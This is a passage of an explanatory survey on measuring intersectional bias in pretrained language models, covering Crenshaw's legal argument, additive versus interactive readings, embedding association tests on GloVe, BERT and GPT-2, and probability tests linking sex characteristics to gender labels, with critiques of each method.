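# Intersectional bias in pretrained language models: measuring learned associations between identity labels

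## What intersectional bias means and how a language model can link identity labels

Intersectional bias is bias towards people who belong to several social groups at once, such as Black women or gay Muslims, beyond what each group membership would predict on its own. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, can show this bias in what it writes about people and how it answers them. One possible cause is an association inside the model, where one thing makes another more or less likely than usual. Some associations link an identity label (a word or phrase that places a person in a social group) to a trait or a job. Others link two identity labels, so that "non-binary" might make "young" more likely.

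The idea of intersectionality comes from American law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that judges and many feminist and antiracist thinkers treated disadvantage as if it ran along a single axis, either race or sex. In practice, race discrimination meant what happened to Black men and sex discrimination meant what happened to white women, so the law protected Black women only where their experience resembled that of one of these groups.

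Her main example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. The plant laid off its most recently hired workers first. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company had employed only one Black woman there before 1970, as a janitor. Some women had worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but no Black women had. GM then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman in production lost her job, while the janitor kept hers.

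Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri was the first to hear the case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). The judge ruled that the women could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both", a phrase that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit later quoted. The sex claim failed, partly because GM had hired women for years. As Crenshaw pointed out, those women were white, so their hiring hid what had happened to Black women. The judge thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another race suit against GM, and dismissed it when the judge in that suit refused.

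The appeals court did not fully accept the district court's reasoning. It upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw noted that other courts had read the law as protecting Black women, but she objected that even those courts treated Black women's claims as an odd variant of the standard case.

### A theory of power and a claim about sums

Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", a line that researchers who measure bias have readily adopted. A few pages later, she gives a more careful account. Black women sometimes experience the same discrimination as white women, and sometimes the same discrimination as Black men. Often they experience the combined effects of both, and sometimes they experience discrimination "as Black women", which is not a sum of the two. She compares this to an accident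 at a crossroads, where the damage may have been done by a car from any direction or by several cars from different directions.

Later scholars have interpreted intersectionality in two ways. The structural reading treats it as a theory of how racism, sexism and other systems of power support one another through laws, employers and institutions, and of what people might do about it. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) used this reading to review 30 papers on fairness in AI, scoring each on six themes from the sociological literature. About 97% touched on complexity, which in AI papers often means trying to be fair to more groups, but only 53% touched on power. Most of the papers treated intersectionality as computing a fairness score for each subgroup.

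The statistical reading is much narrower. It holds that a combination of identities differs from the sum of its parts, but it does not explain why. People who work with it tend to admit this. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) call it "a working definition rather than the theory's own" in *LLM GerryMandering*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences about each kind of person below, and someone counts how many give the person a low-paid job.

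| Low-paid jobs per 100 sentences (invented numbers) | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10 | 16 |
| Black | 14 | 20 if the effects only add; 29 if they interact |

Being a woman adds 6 among white people, and being Black adds 4 among men. If these effects add together, the count for Black women is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, the additive prediction. A count of 29 exceeds this prediction by 9, and that excess is the interaction. An interaction can also be negative, as with a count of 12, which is 8 below the prediction.

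In the additive case, Black women still get the low-paid job more often than anyone else in the table, and twice as often as white men. A study that tests only whether the combination fares worse than each identity alone would report intersectional bias here, because 20 is more than both 16 and 14, even though the identities don't interact. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes most AI work on intersectionality as closer to an additive model, in which disadvantages add up, than to an interactive one. So most experiments on language models fit the statistical reading, but many measure gaps between subgroups without calculating the result expected from the separate identities.

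The count for Black women can also be compared with a product instead of a sum. In the table, being a woman multiplies the white man's figure by 1.6 and being Black multiplies it by 1.4. Multiplying by both gives a prediction of 22.4 for Black women, so a count of 20 looks slightly low. In *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) reviewed 707 articles, mostly from psychology, sociology and health research. They point out that several common regression methods test against the product by default, but they consider departures from the sum more useful for judging how many people a combination harms.

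Bauer and colleagues also warn against treating a test for interaction as a test of intersectionality. In their view, intersectionality requires researchers to consider social power and not to assume that people at different intersections are alike. It does not predict that people with the most marginalised identities always fare worst. *Understanding unequal ageing* makes the related point that health differences between subgroups are typically large and mostly additive. An experiment that finds no interaction in a language model therefore does not show that the model treats Black women well, or that Crenshaw was wrong.

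Finding an interaction is also inconclusive, because a model can depart from addition by relying mostly on one identity. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, had eight models predict how Americans with one, two or three stated characteristics would answer survey questions, and compared the predictions with real answers from 15 waves of a large Pew panel. The real answers were close to additive, with each of two combined identities typically keeping about 95% of the effect it had alone. The models' predictions were not additive, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the models' errors to find out how they handled combined identities. A model makes characteristic errors about Black people and different ones about Republicans. If it used both identities, its errors about Black Republicans should resemble the two sets added together,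 but they mostly resembled one set alone. On a scale from 0 (addition) to 1 (reliance on a single identity), the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

That large departure from the additive prediction arises because the model ignores half of the description. Learning an association specific to the combination would be a different fault. The interaction value alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

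Intersectional bias is also hard to measure because the groups can be too small. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case that Crenshaw discusses, the judges would not let a Black woman rely on figures for all women or for all Black workers, and there were too few Black women for their figures alone to prove discrimination. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the same problem in AI: each added identity shrinks the groups, until estimates of how well a system performs for a group become meaningless. Experiments on language models partly avoid this because researchers can write as many test sentences about Black women as they need, but using artificial sentences creates other problems.

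The structural reading covers questions that no such experiment addresses, such as who chose the training text, why some groups hardly appear in it, and who benefits from the finished product. Researchers also choose which groups to measure. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* observes that prominent groups get measured at the expense of others, and that a group's average hides the differences within it.

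Some researchers have tried to consider both readings. In *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm*, Robertson, Magee and Soldatić (2022) tested language models for bias in a sense they describe as narrow. They used a second program to rate how positive the models' sentences were, then compared the average ratings for different identity labels. They also ran workshops in Sydney, including one with 17 first-generation migrant parents from East Asia who cared for autistic adult children. The parents sketched the care robots they would like to have, and many wanted one that could translate between their child and everyone else, which sentiment scores would not have revealed.

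### How a model comes to link words

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. Chang and Bergen (2023) describe the steps in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are mostly words but sometimes pieces of words. For example, "preposterous" may become "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers representing it. Successive layers of calculation mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so that "Black" in "a Black woman" ends up with different numbers from "black" in "black coffee". Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the correct one. The vocabulary usually contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers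 so that the token that actually appeared in the text becomes more probable.

A language model learns whatever regularities in its training text help it predict words, including regularities in how people write about other people. Nobody enters facts about social groups by hand. Robertson and colleagues call language models "engines of metaphor" because their function is to carry associations from old text into new sentences. An association is therefore not a malfunction in itself, since a model that did not make "woman" more likely near "pregnant" would be a poor model of English.

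Researchers look for associations in a model's embeddings or in its probabilities. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar embeddings. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the embedding for "Black woman" is closer to "angry" than the embedding for "white woman" is, that is indirect evidence of an association, since the model may never write the word "angry".

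Probabilities are closer to what a model does, and how to read them depends on the type of model. A masked model, such as BERT, learns by filling in blanks, using the words on both sides. Given "My neighbour is a ___ woman who prays at the mosque", it can use both "woman" and "mosque". A causal model, such as those in the GPT series, predicts each word from the words before it. (Chang and Bergen call this type autoregressive.) At the same blank, it could use only "My neighbour is a". The order of the labels therefore matters in a causal model. One sentence can show whether "Muslim" makes a following "woman" more likely, but testing the reverse requires a new sentence with "woman" first, and any difference between the two results may come from the new wording.

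A causal model can also score a whole sentence by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it. These products soon become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give a sentence probability of 0.001 and a log-probability of about −6.9. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely sentence. If two sentences differ by 1.1, the model assigns one about three times the probability of the other.

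Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a study that adds up effects on log-probabilities compares the combination with the product of the separate effects. In the invented table, such a study would find a small interaction at 20, where adding the counts shows none. Two careful studies could therefore disagree about the same model just because one adds effects on probabilities and the other adds effects on log-probabilities.

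Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it further, first on examples of good responses that people have written, and often then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for responses that people are likely to prefer. The assistant's answers reflect both pretraining and this later training, which may teach it to avoid remarks about someone's race or religion. An assistant that never voices a stereotype may have lost the association or may only have stopped expressing it. A strong association in a pretrained model also does not prove that the assistant made from it will act on that association.

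### Traits, pairings and names

Most research on bias in language models concerns links between a label and a trait, such as "woman" with "nurse" or "Muslim" with "violent". Intersectional work extends this to combinations of labels and looks especially for emergent associations, where a trait is linked to the combination but to neither label alone. An identity pairing is an association between two identity labels. Crenshaw's article opens with a well-known example from human usage, the title of a 1982 anthology of Black women's studies, which begins "All the Women Are White; All the Blacks Are Men". The title mocks the habit of thinking of white people when one hears "women" and of men when one hears "Blacks". Neither word then brings Black women to mind, so they are overlooked even though no insulting trait is involved.

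Many identity pairings are harmless or true. "Widow" goes with "old" because most widows are old, and "lesbian" goes with "woman" by definition. Whether a pairing is biased depends on how far it departs from the facts and how the model uses it. A story generator that makes every non-binary character 22 years old has a problem even if non-binary people are, on average, younger than other people.

Researchers can state an identity with an explicit label or imply it with an identity cue, usually a first name. "Darnell" suggests a man and, to many American readers, a Black man. Names are more realistic because job applications, for example, rarely state the applicant's race. But a name may also suggest an age, a social class or a region, and the experimenter cannot remove these associations. An explicit label is less ambiguous, but writers tend to specify "a Black woman" when race is already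 the subject, so the associations a model learns may reflect articles on discrimination as much as everyday descriptions of people.

A single result is hard to trust. Chang and Bergen found that the models' predictions depend heavily on context, and that slight changes of wording can alter the output a great deal. A pairing is consistent if it reappears in other wordings, in both directions of prediction, in repeated runs or in other models. Few studies try all of these, so it matters which ones a study tried. For example, people asked to picture someone retired picture someone old, and people asked to picture someone old probably picture someone retired. Their answers will be much the same if the question is reworded or put to different people a week later.

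A probing artefact is a difference that the test itself produces. For example, some models are more likely to choose whichever answer is listed first. A rare label such as "genderqueer" also lowers the probability of almost any sentence that contains it because the word is rare, even if the model has learned no bias against genderqueer people. The method of comparison can also mislead. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the models' errors about a pair of identities with the sum of the errors for each identity, the typical cosine was 0.94, close to the 1 that perfect addition would give, but it was still 0.84 when they substituted the errors for a randomly chosen, unrelated characteristic.

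## Embedding tests for women of colour, 2019 to 2024

Early experiments on intersectional bias tested for associations in models' embeddings. Most of them adapted the word embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017 and based on the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to compare how quickly people pair different groups with good and bad words. The embedding version uses the cosine similarity between words' embeddings instead of reaction times.

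### How an embedding association test works

The test needs four lists of words. Two target lists stand for the groups to compare, for example first names common among white men and among Black women. Two attribute lists stand for opposite qualities, often pleasant words such as "love" and "rainbow" and unpleasant ones such as "filth" and "murder". Each name's score is its average cosine similarity with the pleasant words minus its average similarity with the unpleasant words. The numbers below are invented.

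| Name | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Neil | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Peter | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Keisha | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Latoya | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Tamika | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The effect size, d, is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

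d = (mean score of the first group − mean score of the second group) / standard deviation of all scores

Here the men's names average 0.03 and the women's 0.00, and the standard deviation of the six scores is about 0.019, so d is about 1.6. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, and d cannot go above 2 or below −2. Small cosines can still produce a large d. If every cosine in the table were ten times smaller, d would still be about 1.6, because the difference between the averages and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

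A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a gap. The researcher recalculates the gap for every possible way of dividing the names between the two lists. Six names can form two lists of three in 20 ways, and none of the others gives as large a gap as the real one, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. With twelve names in each list, there are about 2.7 million arrangements, so the p-value can be much smaller.

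### Black women's names compared with three other groups

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied the test to GloVe, an older model with one fixed embedding per word, and to ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2, which compute a new embedding each time a word occurs. They put names into bland templates such as "This is Keisha". For the newer models, they measured the embeddings of the name alone, the whole sentence, and the name within the sentence.

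Using pleasant and unpleasant words, the study compared white men's names with Black men's (only race differs), white women's (only gender differs) and Black women's (both differ). Race mattered more than gender, with 9 of 20 results significant at the 0.01 level for Black men and only 2 of 20 for white women. Whenever the result for Black women was significant, it was larger than the matching results for Black men and white women, with one exception in BERT.

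Tan and Celis concluded that Black women face more bias than people with only one of the two minority identities. But the same ordering would appear if race and gender biases were additive, and the effect sizes cannot be used to test this because they cannot be meaningfully summed. For names on their own in the smaller GPT-2, the effect size d was 1.43 for Black men, 1.06 for white women and 1.64 for Black women. The first two sum to 2.49, which is above the test's maximum possible value. Tan and Celis describe their work on how identities interact as preliminary.

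They also used a test that May and colleagues had designed for the "angry Black woman" stereotype. It measures whether Black women's names are closer than white women's names to words that fit the stereotype, such as those for being loud, angry and imposing. Nine results were significant, but effect sizes depended heavily on which embedding they used. In the larger BERT, d was 1.69 for the names alone, 0.08 for the names within a sentence and 0.00 for the whole sentence.

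The table gives the number of significant results for each model, calculated from the percentages that Tan and Celis report.

| Model | Gender tests | Race tests | Intersectional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 16 of 22 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 14 |
| ELMo | 1 of 34 | 3 of 31 | 2 of 21 |
| BERT, smaller | 11 of 34 | 18 of 31 | 15 of 21 |
| BERT, larger | 4 of 34 | 18 of 31 | 8 of 21 |
| GPT | 12 of 34 | 12 of 31 | 7 of 21 |
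| GPT-2, smaller | 8 of 34 | 13 of 31 | 6 of 21 |
| GPT-2, larger | 5 of 34 | 13 of 31 | 2 of 21 |

A low count is weak evidence that a model has little bias. The permutation test is one-sided, so it could never count an effect that runs against the stereotype, such as GPT's −1.15 for Black women's names on their own. The test also failed a basic check in several models. Flowers should be closer to pleasant words than insects are, and in GloVe they clearly were (d = 1.50), but in the smaller GPT-2, d was −0.11 whichever way Tan and Celis measured it. If the test misses an association this basic, it could easily miss a racial stereotype.

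Across the whole study, results often depended on whether the test measured the whole sentence or the name within it. Of the 93 cases with a significant effect on at least one of these measures, 58 had it on only one.

### Thousands of sentences instead of a template

In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced the templates with real sentences containing each name and each attribute word, taken from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. A word's embedding differs slightly from sentence to sentence, so the same four lists can produce a huge number of effect sizes. With five words in each list and only two sentences per word, there are more than a million combinations. For each test, they sampled 10,000 combinations and calculated the effect size, d, for each one. They called this method the contextualized embedding association test.

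To combine the 10,000 results they used a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis, which pools the findings of separate studies. It assumes that the true effect varies from one context to another. The pooled effect is a weighted average, where sample i has the weight

1 / (variance within sample i + variance between samples)

If the effect varies a lot between contexts, the second term dominates and all samples count about equally. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights, so it shrinks as researchers draw more samples. Even a trivial effect can then become significant, which makes effect sizes more informative than p-values. In GPT-2, one test of Black women's names gave a significant effect of 0.02 with 10,000 samples and a nonsignificant effect of 0.05 with 1,000.

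Guo and Caliskan's main intersectional tests compared white men's names with those of Black or Mexican American women. The attributes came from a 2013 survey in which Ghavami and Peplau asked people to write down stereotypes of various groups. The list for Black women included "loud", "confident" and "overweight", and the list for white men included "intelligent", "rich" and "arrogant". The first four rows below give these results. Two of them use only the women's emergent stereotypes, those specific to the combination of race and gender. The other rows come from Guo and Caliskan's tests with pleasant and unpleasant words. A positive number means that the stereotypes match the groups in the first four rows, and that the white men's names are closer to the pleasant words in the rest.

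| White men's names compared with | Attribute words | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women's names | Stereotypes | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Black women's names | Emergent stereotypes | 1.25 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mexican American women's names | Stereotypes | 1.31 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mexican American women's names | Emergent stereotypes | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |
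| Black women's names | Pleasant/unpleasant | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Mexican American women's names | Pleasant/unpleasant | −0.82 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.60 |
| Black men's names | Pleasant/unpleasant | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Guo and Caliskan concluded that women who belong to several minority groups face the strongest bias in these models. The stereotype tests in ELMo and BERT support this, but those tests use words chosen to fit each group, and Guo and Caliskan compare them with race tests that use pleasant and unpleasant words. When the names of women of colour were tested with the same pleasant and unpleasant words, Black women's names were closer to the pleasant words than white men's names were in three of the four models, and Mexican American women's names were closer in all four. In ELMo and BERT, Black men's names were less close to the pleasant words than white men's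 names were. Women's names, including white women's, tended to be close to pleasant words. The embeddings therefore tied women of colour to particular stereotypes without placing them nearer to unpleasant words overall.

These tests also change race and gender together, so a large gap between Black women and white men could come from race, gender, the sum of their effects or something specific to Black women.

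The choice of sentences also had a large effect. Two studies tested how GPT associated white men's and Black women's names with similar sets of pleasant and unpleasant words. Tan and Celis used template sentences and found an effect size (d) of 1.26, while Guo and Caliskan used Reddit sentences and found −0.12.

On average, ELMo had the largest effects, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan suggested that models have weaker general stereotypes the more they adapt a word's embedding to its context. But GPT-2 again did badly on the basic checks. Its effect for flowers and insects was only 0.14, and it placed weapons closer to pleasant words than it placed musical instruments, with a d of −0.27, so its low bias scores may mean only that the test works poorly on it.

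### Searching for emergent associations

An ordinary association test can only measure stereotypes the researcher already has in mind. Guo and Caliskan also designed two methods for finding words associated with an intersectional group. They tried both on GloVe with six groups (Black, white and Mexican American women and men), each represented by 12 first names.

Intersectional bias detection looks for all of a group's associations by comparing the group with each of the others. For Black women, it takes a candidate word's average cosine similarity with their names, subtracts its average with another group's names, and divides by the standard deviation of the cosine similarities. The word counts as associated with Black women if the result is above a threshold in any comparison.

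The method for emergent associations starts from those words and removes any that also score above the threshold in a comparison of women with men, or of Black people with other racial groups. The remaining words should be associated specifically with Black women. The formula in the paper's appendix is looser than this description because, taken literally, it also keeps words linked to only one of the two broader groups, such as a stereotype of Black people in general.

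Guo and Caliskan tested both methods on 98 words, made up of stereotypes from the 2013 survey and 25 names of insects. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the accuracy of answering "no" for every word.

| What the method had to find | Correct words among the 98 | Accuracy | Chance, according to the paper | Accuracy of always saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All associations of Black women | 14 | 81.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
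| All associations of Mexican American women | 13 | 82.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| Emergent associations of Black women | 9 | 84.7% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Emergent associations of Mexican American women | 6 | 65.3% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

The chance figures are a weak baseline for these accuracies because they are just the share of correct words in the list. Rejecting every word would be more accurate than the methods in all four tasks, yet would find no stereotypes. Guo and Caliskan also set their thresholds to balance correct finds against false alarms, so accuracy is a poor way to judge the methods. The test was fairly easy, since a quarter of the words were insects, and they chose the thresholds using the same 98 words on which they reported the results.

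The survey lists behind the test can also make a word look emergent merely because respondents did not write it down for the parent group. "Dark-skinned" counts as emergent for both Black women and Black men because it is missing from the list for African Americans as a whole. It is hard to believe that people link dark skin to Black women and Black men but not to Black people.

Even with perfect lists, this method can find an emergent association where there is no interaction. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and being Black and being a woman each raise a word's score by 0.3. Neither identity reaches the threshold alone, but together they reach 0.6, so the association counts as emergent even though the two effects only add.

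### Traits at the crossings of race, gender and class

Names reveal little about identities such as religion, disability or sexual orientation. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, therefore used a list of words for each group, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent" for rich people. They wanted a simple procedure that social scientists could apply to any large body of text.

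In one study, researchers started with 100 personality traits, half very positive and half very negative, and calculated each trait's average cosine similarity with the words for each group. A trait's position on the race axis was its average for "white" minus its average for "Black". They built gender and class axes in the same way, then crossed two axes to form four quadrants and counted the traits in each. In GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, 59% of the traits fell in the quadrant for white men and 5% in the quadrant for Black women.

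These shares varied widely between models. For BERT, the ranges below cover three ways of extracting the embeddings.

| Share of traits | GloVe, web text | GloVe, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59% | 46% | 40% | 26–35% |
| White women | 30% | 21% | 24% | 45–61% |
| Black men | 6% | 10% | 15% | 2–9% |
| Black women | 5% | 23% | 21% | 6–19% |

White men were associated with the most traits in all the models with fixed embeddings, but in BERT it was white women. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that a model like BERT, which processes the labels together, may give more weight to a less expected combination of a powerful and a less powerful group. They did not test this explanation.

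The researchers checked the procedure against real data by applying it to 143 occupations. The GloVe embeddings put 59% of them in the quarter for white men and 9% in the quarter for Black women, compared with 48% and 5% in American labour statistics. The procedure was worse at placing individual occupations. It put 57% in the right quarter for race and gender, which was no better than chance by their own test. When they kept only occupations with a clearly lopsided workforce, the share rose to 69%, which was better than chance.

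The procedure provides little evidence about how race and gender interact. In the web-text GloVe, 65% of traits fell on the male side and 89% on the white side. If race and gender were unrelated, 58% would fall in the quadrant for white men and 4% in the quadrant for Black women. Charlesworth and colleagues found almost exactly these shares. The axes also come from separate lists for race and gender, so they cannot detect a trait tied only to the combination "Black woman". The researchers acknowledge that crossing independent axes may not suit theories in which intersections produce something new. In BERT they used full phrases such as "rich Black woman", but they averaged over the other identities to place a trait on each axis, which removes any interaction.

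They also examined how positive the traits were, after rescaling the axes so that the four quarters held more similar numbers of traits. Class made the greatest difference. Of the traits for rich white people, 78% were positive, compared with 21% for poor Black people. The range for race and gender was much narrower, from 56% for white men to 43% for Black men, with Black women at 48%.

### Pleasantness as a direction

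Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, measured pleasantness with a simple classifier instead of comparing cosines. They trained it to find the direction in the model's embedding space that best separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones. A new word's position along that direction shows how strongly the model associates it with pleasantness. Psychologists call pleasantness valence, so the method is known as valence projection.

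The method uses a template that describes one person with several labels. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used a version with twelve slots before the word "person", each with a choice of two opposite labels, such as "white" and "black". They measured the valence of "person", a neutral word whose embedding changes with the labels before it. To find the effect of race, they subtracted the average valence over sentences with "black" from the average over sentences with "white", then divided the difference by the standard deviation.

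Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues studied twelve characteristics, including age, weight, religion and literacy. They found the strongest bias for gender identity, social class and sexual orientation, and the largest and best-performing model they tested was also more biased. The template let them include transgender and gay people, whom tests based on first names usually leave out. Although the sentences combine many identities, each result describes one characteristic averaged over the other labels. This hides any effect specific to a combination, so the study is "intersectional" in a looser sense.

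### One effect size, several patterns

Every association test compares two groups, so the same effect size can come from very different patterns. In the invented example at the start of this section, the Black women's names were on average neither pleasant nor unpleasant, yet d was 1.6. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) addresses this by reporting results at three levels: the usual effect size, a separate effect size for each group, and the four average cosines behind them.

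Each group can lean towards the pleasant words, the unpleasant words or neither, so two groups have nine possible patterns. Three of the original 2017 tests, repeated on GloVe, had similar overall effects but different patterns.

| Groups | Overall effect | First group alone | Second group alone | First group's cosines (pleasant, unpleasant) | Second group's cosines (pleasant, unpleasant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
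| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.12, 0.16 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| White and Black people's names | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.12, 0.09 | −0.01, 0.00 |

People usually read a difference between two groups in an embedding test as meaning that one is associated with pleasant words and the other with unpleasant words. This was true of instruments and weapons, but not of the groups in any of the social tests in GloVe. Young and old people's names were both associated with pleasant words, the young ones slightly more so. Black people's names had almost no similarity to either kind of word, which Wolfe and colleagues think is because these names were rare in the training text. If so, the solution may be more varied text, since filtering out hostile text could make the names even rarer.

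The multi-level test also helps to explain the odd results for GPT-2. In the smallest version, the average cosines were all between 0.97 and 0.99, so nearly all embeddings pointed in the same direction and their differences carried little information. In the largest version, the averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.49. From the smallest version to the largest, d rose from 0.42 to 1.65 for flowers and insects, and from 0.23 to 0.91 for white and Black people's names. The small GPT-2's apparent lack of bias was therefore probably a probing artefact, and bigger models are not necessarily less biased.

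Wording can reverse an overall effect. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, pictures of white people were closer to pleasant words than pictures of Black people were, with an effect size (d) of 1.05. When Wolfe and colleagues put "a picture that brings to mind" before each word, d became −1.20. With either wording, pictures of each group, measured separately, were closer to the unpleasant words than to the pleasant ones.

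Wolfe and colleagues tested race, gender and age separately, and their method does not work with Guo and Caliskan's sampled sentences. The method could still improve intersectional tests, because raw average scores, unlike effect sizes, can be added and subtracted. Scores for white men, white women and Black men would give an additive prediction for Black women, which researchers could compare with the actual score.

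### Using these tests on newer models

The effect sizes measured on GloVe (2014) and GPT-2 (2019) are evidence about those models and their training text, and do not show how biased current models are. The tests are also hard to run on the strongest current models because they require embeddings that developers rarely release. Guo and Caliskan could not include GPT-3 for this reason.

Models with openly available weights can still be tested, though preferably not with cosines. Zhang and colleagues avoided cosines because newer models' embeddings also tend to point in similar directions. They instead used valence projection on 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. To check the method, they compared the models' valence for ordinary words with human ratings and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.87. But even this method depends on technical choices,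 since the correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.71 when they used the first piece of each word instead of the last.

Researchers can also study word associations directly. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) describes a network of associated words and a way to measure whether the words most strongly connected with a religion, an ethnic group or a sexual orientation are pleasant to people.

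Cosine tests remain most useful where a product relies on cosines, as image search often does. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports tests of models that link images and text, using groups defined by both race and gender. Black women had the most negative associations in the embeddings. The study also found that biases in the embeddings carried over into the 500 sentences that a model retrieved for each image.

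## Predicting one identity label from another

The embedding tests mostly measured links between groups and traits. To test whether a model links two identities to each other, researchers can name one in a sentence and measure the probability the model assigns to the other. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) did this with sex and gender in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. They started from the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that language helps create gender categories as well as describing them. They asked whether models have learned what they call the folk understanding of gender, in which everyone is either a man or a woman for life, as determined by their body.

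### Gender labels after a sex characteristic

Each test sentence opens with a context such as "The person who has testosterone is". The researchers record the probability of seven endings, which are "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use. Five of the ten contexts name a characteristic that people usually consider male (male, penis, prostate, testosterone, XY chromosomes), and five name a female counterpart. Of the ten characteristics, only "male" and "female" are identity labels, so most of the audit measures links between a label and a feature of the body rather than between two identity labels.

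The gender label always comes last, so the same sentences work for both masked and causal models. When a model splits a label into several tokens, the researchers add up the tokens' log-probabilities.

A label can get a low probability just because it is rare, so Hafner and colleagues added a baseline of words that cannot describe a person. They generated 50 random nouns of 9 to 13 letters and removed "bartender", "instructor" and "creationist", which can describe people. The median probability of the remaining 47, which include "windscreen" and "courthouse", shows how much probability the model gives to a nonsensical ending.

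They tested 16 pretrained models: four versions each of GPT-2, T5 and Llama 3, and two each of RoBERTa and Mistral. The smallest has about 60 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest about 71 billion. In every context, every model's most likely ending was either "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama model and Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, gave the conventional answer in all ten contexts. The largest T5 model put all five other labels below the median noun, and Mixtral did the same with "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".

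Hafner and colleagues suggest that the T5 model may not have learned that these words refer to people. They may be right, but the baseline can't establish this, because its nouns are similar to the labels in length but not necessarily in frequency. T5 could assign "courthouse" a higher probability than "genderqueer" just because "courthouse" is a more common word. A fairer test would check whether "The person who" raises the probability of "genderqueer" more than it raises that of "courthouse".

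Word frequency also affects the study's finding about model size. Each model's score rises when conventional endings are likely and falls when unconventional ones are. Scores increased with model size, from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But "nonbinary" and the other four labels count as unconventional in all ten contexts, so a model that made them less likely in every context would get a higher score even if the sex characteristic had no effect on its predictions.

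A second measure avoids this problem by comparing one label's log-probability in two matched contexts, for example after "testosterone" and after "estrogen". A label's rarity lowers its probability in both contexts, so the effect cancels out. Male characteristics usually made "a man" more likely, and did so more consistently in larger models, which gives the finding about size some independent support. Female characteristics tended to make "a woman" more likely. The transgender and non-binary labels leaned slightly towards female characteristics in many of the smaller models, but followed no consistent pattern in the larger ones.

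These results come from one sentence frame, and rewording it may change the probabilities. Hafner and colleagues say that even small differences are meaningful because a model returns the same probabilities every time, but this is true only when the prompt is identical. They also don't compare the probabilities with population figures. Most people with a prostate are men, so an accurate model would favour "a man" too, and the scores alone can't distinguish an accurate association from an exaggerated one.

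### Lift and pointwise mutual information

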